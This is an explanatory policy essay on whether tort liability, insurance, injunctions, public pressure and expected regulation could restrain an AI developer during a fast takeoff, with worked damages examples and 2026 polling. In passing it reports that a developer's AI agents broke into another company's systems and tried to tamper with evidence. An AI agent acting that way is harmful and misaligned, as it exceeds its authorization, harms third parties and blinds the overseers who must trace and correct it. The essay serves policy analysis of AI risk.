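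More staff could have shortened the Australian delay. A monitored inbox and a clear line to senior officials might have cut the two weeks between OpenAI's email and the public announcement to a day, saving 13 of the 145 days. OpenAI could also put more people and computing power into reviewing its agents' activity, and says it now spends over $500,000 a day on this.

OpenAI waited 29 days between its internal record and its email because it chose to keep investigating before telling anyone. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened that wait without requiring more officials.

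Some of the remaining time protects people and companies from mistakes. Hawley gave OpenAI 22 days to reply to accusations, one of which METR had not established. The FTC must gather evidence before it sues, and the company can then defend itself in court. The Senate proposal would also let a developer challenge an order blocking a release. More staff could speed up the reading and drafting, but the accused company would still need time to answer. More staff would not have shortened the election recess either, though the recess was not meant to prevent mistakes.

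Both incidents caused limited damage, so governments might act faster after a disaster than they did in these cases. A large number of deaths could bring Congress back early or lead officials to use emergency powers.

Even a much faster version of the Australian response would struggle to keep up with an eight-week takeoff. Suppose OpenAI had detected and reported the intrusion immediately, and the government had announced it a day later. If the rapid review had still taken 47 days, the government would have accepted its recommendations on day 48, with eight days of the takeoff left to turn them into law.

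## Can lawsuits and damages deter a developer during a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff doesn't by itself stop liability from deterring a developer, because a company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit years before anyone files it. If its managers expect a careless training run to cost billions in damages, they have a reason to be careful now, even if the trial would start long after the takeoff had ended. Companies may also prepare for laws that legislatures haven't yet passed, but tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, is already in force.

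Courts use two basic rules to decide whether a company must pay for harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Either rule deters a company only to the extent that it expects to pay.

### Liability or safety rules?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

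Anthropic understands its unreleased models better than any regulator does, which is a reason to favour liability for AI, because a company that faces damages can use what it knows to choose its own precautions. But a company may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the damages. Both are reasons to favour regulation, since a safety rule applies even to a company that could never pay for a disaster. The cost of running either system probably matters least, since only a few companies build the most capable models. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

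He had set out the mathematics a year earlier. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise its total expected cost:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on safety, and q is the probability that somebody sues after one. A company that is sued pays the harm, h, or its total assets, y, whichever is smaller. In this model, combining regulation and liability usually works best, because regulation sets a minimum standard and liability pushes the most dangerous companies to exceed it. But if the chance of a lawsuit (q) or the company's assets (y) are low enough, no company does more than the standard requires, and adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

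### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

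Shavell's formula has no term for delay, but companies value a payment due in five years at less than the same payment due today. Adding a discount for delay gives:

deterrent = chance of liability × min(harm, assets) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose an AI disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm, and the developer has $100 billion in assets. The developer has a 30% chance of being held liable, a judgment would take five years, and it discounts future payments by 15% a year. The expected payment is 30% of $100 billion, or $30 billion, and five years of discounting roughly halves that to $15 billion. The deterrent is therefore about 1.5% of the harm.

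Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most.

| Change to the example | Deterrent | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 1.5% |
| Judgment is immediate | $30 billion | 3% |
| Liability is certain | $50 billion | 5% |
| Assets are $1,000 billion | $149 billion | 15% |

The developer's limited assets weaken the deterrent most. Even if courts ruled instantly and always held the developer liable, the deterrent would rise only to a tenth of the harm. Liability would therefore be a weak deterrent against a disaster this large even in a slow takeoff. It works better for smaller harms that the company could pay for in full.

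A company with $100 billion that faces $15 billion in liability for a $1 trillion disaster multiplies that liability by the probability of the disaster. A precaution that lowers this probability by one percentage point prevents $10 billion of expected harm but saves the company only $150 million. If the precaution costs $200 million, the company has no financial reason to take it.

### How long does a lawsuit take?

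Five years is a reasonable assumption for how long a large case takes. In the year to September 2025, the median federal civil trial began 34.8 months after filing, and the median jury trial 37.0 months after, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. These figures leave out the time before filing, the trial itself and any appeal.

The wait for trial varies by district. In the year to June 2026, the median was 18.8 months in Eastern Virginia, 29.9 in Northern California and 73.3 in Eastern California, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the other circuits. Northern California, which includes San Francisco, had a median of 38.9 months in the year to September 2025, but that figure came from only 38 trials, so a few unusual cases could have moved it a lot.

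If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in Northern California on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, and the case took the median time to reach trial, the trial would start in January 2029. In a worked example from Chan and colleagues, AI research reaches ten times its starting pace after 17 months. With the same wait, a lawsuit filed at the start of those 17 months would reach trial about 13 months after they ended.

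Of the 355,243 civil cases in U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* for the year to September 2025, only 1,462 ended during trial. Most end through settlement, dismissal or another early ruling. The median civil case in Northern California lasted seven months in the year to June 2026. A settlement can lead to earlier payment, but its size depends on what both sides expect a court to award.

Lawsuits over harm to many people can take longer to resolve. The federal district court in northern Florida closed 148,428 cases in the year to September 2025, and the median case took 47.7 months. Most were probably part of the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs. A large AI disaster might well produce a similar backlog.

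Two chatbot lawsuits show how companies can react before a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, over four months after their 16-year-old son's suicide.

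OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. The companies also faced critical press coverage and questions from officials, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of these changes. A five-week response is fast enough to matter in an eight-week takeoff, but parental controls were a modest change to a public product. A developer would lose far more by pausing internal research while competitors continued.

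### What does a fast takeoff change?

A fast takeoff could make legal delay weaken the threat of damages more, even if the courts took no longer. A developer that expects to double its money every year should discount future payments at 100% a year rather than 15%. The $30 billion expected payment in the example would then have a present value of about $0.9 billion, less than 0.1% of the harm.

Proving who caused the harm could also get harder. Shavell gave two reasons why injurers escape lawsuits: the harm may be hard to trace to its source or spread across many people. AI agents could add a third by tampering with evidence, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still traced that attack to its own agents in nine days. If developers keep secure records and courts can obtain them, causation could be easier to prove than it is for many kinds of pollution.

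Damages might also no longer matter by the time a court awards them. A disaster could leave nobody able to sue, or the developer could become too powerful for a court to make it pay. If managers see only a one-in-five chance that a court could still collect, the $15 billion deterrent falls to $3 billion.

A successful takeoff might, however, make the developer rich enough to pay. In this example, it would no longer be judgment-proof if its assets grew to $1,000 billion before judgment. But the prospect of such wealth also gives it a reason to take the risk. Suppose that skipping a two-month safety review would raise expected profit by $5 billion and the chance of disaster by one percentage point. On the original assumptions, expected damages would rise by $150 million, or 3% of the added profit.

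A fast takeoff would remove the chance to learn from court decisions, though it wouldn't change the assets a developer has when it starts or the law then in force. Companies gradually learn what counts as reasonable care from judgments against others, but an eight-week takeoff would end before the first judgment. Developers would have to guess how a court might later judge methods that didn't exist when the takeoff began.

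### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the main advocate of using liability to control catastrophic AI risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He thinks tort law's main advantage is that it directly addresses the central problem of advanced AI, which is that developers put other people at risk.

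Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI development, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law considers these activities abnormally dangerous, so people who engage in them must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Victims of an AI accident would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. If this doubled the chance of liability in the example to 60%, the deterrent would double to $30 billion, still only 3% of the harm.

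Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they cause, suggests that negligence can deter them better than strict liability. Suppose again that a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability with the original $15 billion deterrent, the precaution reduces the company's expected loss by only $150 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. The precaution therefore removes its whole expected loss of $300 million (2% of $15 billion), which makes it worth the cost.

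Negligence works better in this example only because the example assumes that a court can recognise the right precaution and is equally likely to hold a careless company liable under either rule. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a new way of training AI. Negligence also doesn't discourage activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. Strict liability therefore seems better at deterring companies from starting dangerous training runs, though it may be worse at encouraging individual precautions.

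Neither rule requires a court to act during the takeoff, but developers have to know beforehand which one will apply. Legislatures could settle this. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer includes civil penalties for violations, which could apply before anybody is hurt.

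### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster before any harm occurs. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance each year and the law requires the developer to insure itself for the full $1,000 billion. On the same assumptions about liability and delay, a fair premium would be about $1.5 billion a year. This is ten times the $150 million in damages the uninsured developer expects to pay, because an insurer would also cover harm that exceeds the developer's assets. If the premium fell when the developer took precautions, the developer would also have an immediate reason to take them.

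Whether compulsory insurance makes a developer more careful depends on whether insurers can see what the developer does. Shavell showed that if they can, compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care. If they can't, insurance can make safety worse, because the company pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer risks its own assets. In his hypothetical example, an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for without the policy.

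Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argued that minimum asset requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity, including some whose participation would benefit society. Excluding companies that can't cover the harm might be acceptable for the most dangerous AI research, but it would leave that research to the richest companies.

Insurers would struggle to keep up with a takeoff. METR's team needed eleven weeks to assess research at Anthropic, so an equally thorough inspection would outlast an eight-week takeoff. An insurer would need continuous access to the developer's systems and the right to change the premium immediately. Insurance might work at that speed if the law made it a condition of operating and the policy lapsed automatically once AI took over a stated share of the research. The developer would then have to stop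 without anyone having to win a lawsuit first.

Insurers may also be unable to cover such a large disaster. An insurer that can't pay $1,000 billion in damages is judgment-proof too. In the example, a $100 billion policy would only raise the money available to victims from $100 billion to $200 billion.

### Damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover, and others would leave nobody to compensate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to address both with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer that caused a smaller, related accident would pay for that accident and for the catastrophe it had risked.

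Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. A court can't collect for the catastrophe, so it would have to recover that $1 billion through punitive damages for the smaller accident. Because the accident has only a 10% chance of happening, those damages would have to be $10 billion. If victims won only 30% of their cases, the figure would rise to about $33 billion, which a developer with $100 billion could still pay.

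US courts would be unlikely to award $10 billion in punitive damages under current law. They usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. This award would be 100 times the compensation. The court would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

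Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could encourage companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings. He proposes larger punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is the right principle, but courts would have little evidence to help them apply it to a new kind of system.

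Large awards could also discourage companies from reporting near misses. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against sending its voluntary email about the Medicare portal if the admission could have cost the company $10 billion. A legal duty to report, with penalties for hiding an incident, would reduce this problem.

Weil's proposal could have most of its deterrent effect before a takeoff, if smaller accidents happen early enough and developers already expect to pay for them. It would deter much less in the final eight weeks, because a developer that had avoided accidents until then could expect the takeoff to finish before anyone calculated the damages for one.

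The Berkman Klein Center's more recent *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* combines the punitive damages Weil proposes with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The combination covers more of the problem than any one measure would, but only the insurance requirement could make a developer pay before an accident.

### Could a court stop a developer within days?

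Courts can order a company to stop an activity as well as to pay damages. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, in some cases before hearing from the other side. An order issued before the other side is heard lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once for the same period. Together, the two periods would cover half of an eight-week takeoff. After a hearing, the judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the trial.

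Judges have used this power quickly against a possible catastrophe. In March 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The court granted a restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction less than three weeks later. The government had the article and experts who could testify about the danger. It dropped the case that September, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

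Private citizens have found it much harder to get a court to delay a project they consider dangerous. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The accelerator started up on 10 September, and the court dismissed the case 16 days later for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court later held that Wagner's fears were too speculative to give him standing, the legal right to bring a case. Physicists had good reasons to reject those fears, but someone with a better-founded fear of an AI takeoff would face the same legal test and have to show a concrete threat of injury to themselves.

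To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Most of the evidence about a takeoff would be inside the company, so an outsider might need a whistleblower to have any chance. Private plaintiffs usually also have to post security to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Pausing a leading developer's research could cause billions of dollars in losses, though judges have discretion over the amount of security.

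Even a company that AI agents have already attacked could struggle to get an injunction. Hugging Face could identify a concrete injury, but the attack had ended three days before its announcement. A past injury can support a claim for damages, but to get an injunction, Hugging Face would have had to show a real and immediate threat of another attack, and OpenAI held the evidence about what its agents might do next.

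## How quickly does public pressure form, and when does it change decisions?

Public pressure avoids the obstacles that keep most people from getting an injunction. People don't need legal standing or proof that they were personally harmed to sign a petition, boycott a product or vote against a senator. Pressure can also work before a law exists, because a company or politician may give in to avoid worse trouble later.

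Public opinion can change within days or weeks of a shocking event. Organising people to march, strike or campaign usually takes weeks or months, though an existing movement can act much sooner. This pressure can then take anywhere from days to decades to produce a decision that binds a developer. An eight-week takeoff leaves time for opinions to change and probably for protests, but these would affect the takeoff only if somebody with power made a binding decision within weeks.

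### Why do only some shocks change policy?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland added that the event must cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Focusing events can put a neglected issue on the agenda immediately, but a law may still take a long time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, one of Birkland's cases, helped end a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, but the resulting law still took 17 months.

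John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why similar shocks can have different results. Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently, and that major change becomes likely when all three come together, an opportunity he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready. If a shock lasts only weeks, legislators will probably adopt something already drafted or nothing at all, and the draft may fit the new problem badly.

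In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people ignore a problem for years until an event alarms them and they want it solved. Their interest fades as they realise what a solution would require, and another issue replaces it. Interest would probably take longer than eight weeks to fade, so the public might still be alarmed when a fast takeoff ended. Fading interest is a greater danger after an earlier warning. If an accident happens a year before the takeoff and people lose interest in it, the takeoff may begin without the rules that the accident could have produced.

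### How fast did governments respond to past shocks?

| Shock | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 11 March 2011 | Germany orders its oldest reactors to shut down | 4 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | President Bush signs the Patriot Act | 45 |
| First confirmed US case of Covid-19, 21 January 2020 | California orders residents to stay at home | 58 |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 December 2012 | New York tightens its gun laws | 32 |
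| Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 December 2012 | Congress passes no gun-control law | None |

Germany acted fastest. Its government could use a power in the existing nuclear law and return to an earlier government's policy, set out in a 2002 law, of phasing out nuclear energy. Opponents of nuclear power were also well organised. The day after the earthquake, tens of thousands of them formed a human chain near Stuttgart in a protest they had already planned. An important state election was two weeks away. Parliament voted for a permanent phase-out on day 111, which would have been too late for an eight-week takeoff, but by then the reactors had been off for more than three months. The authorities acted so quickly that they didn't give one plant's owner a proper hearing, which was part of the reason German courts later ruled that plant's shutdown order unlawful.

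The Patriot Act needed a vote in Congress, but the Justice Department already had a list of surveillance powers it wanted, and almost nobody in the Senate was willing to oppose them. When Covid-19 spread, California's governor could use emergency powers. Public-health plans already covered school closures and bans on gatherings, and he could copy China and Italy, which had gone further. Covid-19 is probably the closest of these cases to a takeoff, because the harm from delay grew every day. If infections double every three days, waiting ten days makes the outbreak about ten times as large.

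After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill was ready and President Obama wanted to sign it, but the Senate blocked it 124 days after the shooting, when it won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. New York passed a law in response to the shooting within five weeks because its governor and legislature agreed.

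The fast responses all had visible harm, a proposal already worked out, and officials who were able and willing to act. After Sandy Hook, Congress had the first two but not the third. A handful of well-known cases can't establish a rule, but the contrast with New York suggests that strong public support achieves little when the people who can block a decision oppose it.

### Four days at OpenAI

Pressure has already forced an AI company to reverse a major decision within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return.

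OpenAI's employees had a single demand, which a board of four people could grant. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and OpenAI could not operate without them. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares might have collapsed. They used their power to defend the company's leader against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so fast staff pressure won't necessarily make a developer more cautious.

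A takeoff would weaken employees' pressure on their company. If AI did nearly all the research, a walkout by the researchers would disrupt the company much less than it would have disrupted OpenAI in 2023. Staff have the most influence before full automation, when they are also less certain that a takeoff is coming.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change public opinion?

Americans were already uneasy about AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 6 in 10 of the 1,005 registered voters interviewed in January said the use of AI was moving too quickly. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said the same of AI development, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, after the break-in, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly,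 according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). These polls asked different questions of different groups, so they don't show that concern fell, but they give no sign of a large jump.

Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026. Other measures rose before the break-in. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

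News about AI spread much faster than opinions changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended eight days later, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but chance alone could produce a three-point difference between samples of this size.

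Concern about extinction has changed more, but mainly among liberals. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A wider gap could make it harder to win Republican votes for a law.

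Public support also depends on the action proposed. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup question about keeping safety rules, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll about a pause. The table compares these two polls with a question from the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| What the poll asked about | Who answered | In favour |
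|---|---|---|
| Government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | US adults, 2025 | 80% |
| Slowing AI development | 1,277 US adults, September 2026 | 55% |
| Pausing AI development to reduce risks | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | 48% |

Differences in date and method may explain some of the gap, but the pattern fits Downs's point about cost. Only 13% called a slowdown a bad thing, while 31% opposed a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 adults wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Halting a takeoff would require a pause or a complete stop, which are less popular than a slowdown.

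All these polls predate any AI disaster, so they may be a poor guide to what people would demand after one. Lakshya Jain, political data director of the online magazine The Argument, compared AI with abortion in a discussion the magazine published. He said polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

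### Who organised, and around what?

Some people had organised before the break-in. A photograph published with Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) shows protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in March, calling for a pause in AI development. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with over 1,100 signatures. The timing suggests the letter was a response to the incident, though collecting so many signatures may have taken longer than a week.

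More people signed the letter than signed the one OpenAI's staff wrote in 2023, but they did not make up nearly all of one company's workforce, as the OpenAI signers did. Staff pressure continued in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic over the danger to humanity. The Blaze credits warnings from current and former Anthropic employees with prompting Amodei to call for a slowdown. If that is right, the warnings changed a chief executive's public position within weeks, but his statement did not commit any company to slowing down.

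The broadest public campaign was against data centres. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans in the March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. This opposition led to binding rules in November, when voters in many places approved local restrictions. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute favours light regulation and has a reason to play down the result, but the type of restriction still matters, because a zoning rule can delay a new building without affecting research on chips that are already running.

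### What part did AI play in the midterms?

AI was not among the main issues in the Democrats' victory on 3 November 2026. Voters in a survey named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues, according to News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. Over half said the same of AI data centres, but these were not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

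An exit poll that lets voters name many major factors can't show that AI decided the election. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI policy, guesses that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important cause of the backlash. That seems reasonable. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how several winning Democrats campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. But the party also won in many places for reasons unrelated to AI.

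The evidence from campaign spending is no clearer. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which supports stricter regulation, spent over $63 million, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, but many of its candidates had safe seats. It also helped defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

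Elections are too infrequent to be a reliable check on a fast takeoff. The United States holds a federal general election every two years, so an eight-week takeoff starting at a random time would have about a one-in-thirteen chance of including one. The winners would take office about two months after the election.

### The gap between opinion and policy

About eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and prefers to let the companies police themselves.

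Trump's veto makes the gap hard to close. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat supported a strict AI law, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Voters also have little direct influence over Trump, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. They can still pressure Republicans in Congress who want to keep their seats, but AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI. Those adults may see little reason to switch parties over it.

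Congress could attach smaller measures to a defence or budget bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Wiblin doubts that this would be enough. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and that winning Trump over or overriding him will take another event at least as shocking. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, so that it is ready in the days and weeks after such an event, which is essentially Kingdon's advice.

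In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams. After a disaster, Congress might adopt such a bill quickly, and perhaps with little scrutiny of how the ban would work.

### What would the public see?

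A takeoff inside a company might not include a focusing event. If the company's AI agents developed better training methods every week, there would be nothing to photograph and no outside victim like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

A data centre looks and sounds the same whether its chips answer customers' questions or do AI research. The neighbours would already have noticed the noise and the electricity bills before the takeoff began. Customers might see better products, but only if the company released them. Pollsters could ask people about AI in general, but not about a project that nobody outside the company knew existed.

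Employees could tell the public what was happening. If a credible leak came on the first day of an eight-week takeoff, a response as fast as the Patriot Act, which took 45 days, might arrive 11 days before the takeoff ended. If the leak came in the third week, a response that fast would arrive too late. The company could also dispute the leaker's account, and reporters would need time to check it without access to the company's systems.

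## Does the prospect of future rules change what developers do now?

A company that expects a law can change its behavior before the law takes effect, or even before anybody has written it. The company might comply early to avoid having to redesign its work in a hurry later. It might regulate itself, hoping to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. It might lobby to block or shape the law, or rush to finish whatever the law would restrict. Early compliance and self-regulation would make a developer more careful before a takeoff. Rushing would make it less careful, and lobbying could lead to better or worse rules.

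### Self-regulation under threat

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how a threat of regulation can make companies restrain themselves. Consumers can push for a law against pollution, but a political campaign takes time and money. Companies can deter the campaign by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that a law would bring too little extra benefit to be worth the effort.

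Suppose a law would be worth $30 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them $10 million. If companies do nothing, consumers campaign and end up $20 million better off. If companies make voluntary cuts worth $21 million to consumers, the law would add only $9 million, so nobody campaigns. Consumers are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won the law. The companies gain too if the voluntary cuts cost them less than the law would have.

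The amount of restraint depends on how easily people can organise. If the campaign cost $25 million, voluntary cuts worth just over $5 million would prevent it. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a developer would do only enough to prevent a campaign, which might be much less than the danger requires.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases more when membership grew. The result supports the model, but companies may have been responding to other pressures, since conservation groups can also organise boycotts and their members may be customers or employees. Innes and Sam (2008) list other possible motives for voluntary cuts, including avoiding lawsuits, attracting fewer inspections and encouraging stricter standards that raise rivals'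 costs.

### When does a threat work?

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that government will step in. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *Introduction. The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, ask whether private rule-making can solve problems without that possibility. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves.

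The threat of a law works only if companies believe that the government can carry it out, that the law would be worse for them than restraint, and that restraint would make the law less likely. They also need to cooperate, since one careless company could provoke a law that applies to all of them. A threat can make cooperation harder. In one European case, an industry's attempt to regulate itself began to fail after the European Commission credibly threatened harsh legislation, apparently because the threat worsened the companies' disagreements. Competition law can be another obstacle. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that AI developers can coordinate on safety.

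In the United States, the threat of a strict federal law is fairly weak while President Trump can veto one. His administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition rules out anything stronger. If so, a company can take a request for a pledge as a sign that no law is coming.

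### Did AI developers comply early?

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. These frameworks describe how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, so regulation was already a threat. But the companies had other possible motives. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and all three companies wanted to recruit researchers who cared about it and reassure business customers.

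In February 2025, Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft of one, weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Both companies had promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They kept the promise even though federal rules had become less likely, which suggests that reputation or the prospect of European rules mattered more. But in June 2025 Amodei argued that companies' incentives to be open might change as their models became more powerful, and that legislation might then be necessary, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

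The EU's Code of Practice gives a clearer test, because the companies knew which law was coming and when. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the companies that signed it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All of them faced the same law and dates, so expecting a rule can't fully explain who signed. Signing may also have helped companies sell to European businesses that wanted assurance about the law.

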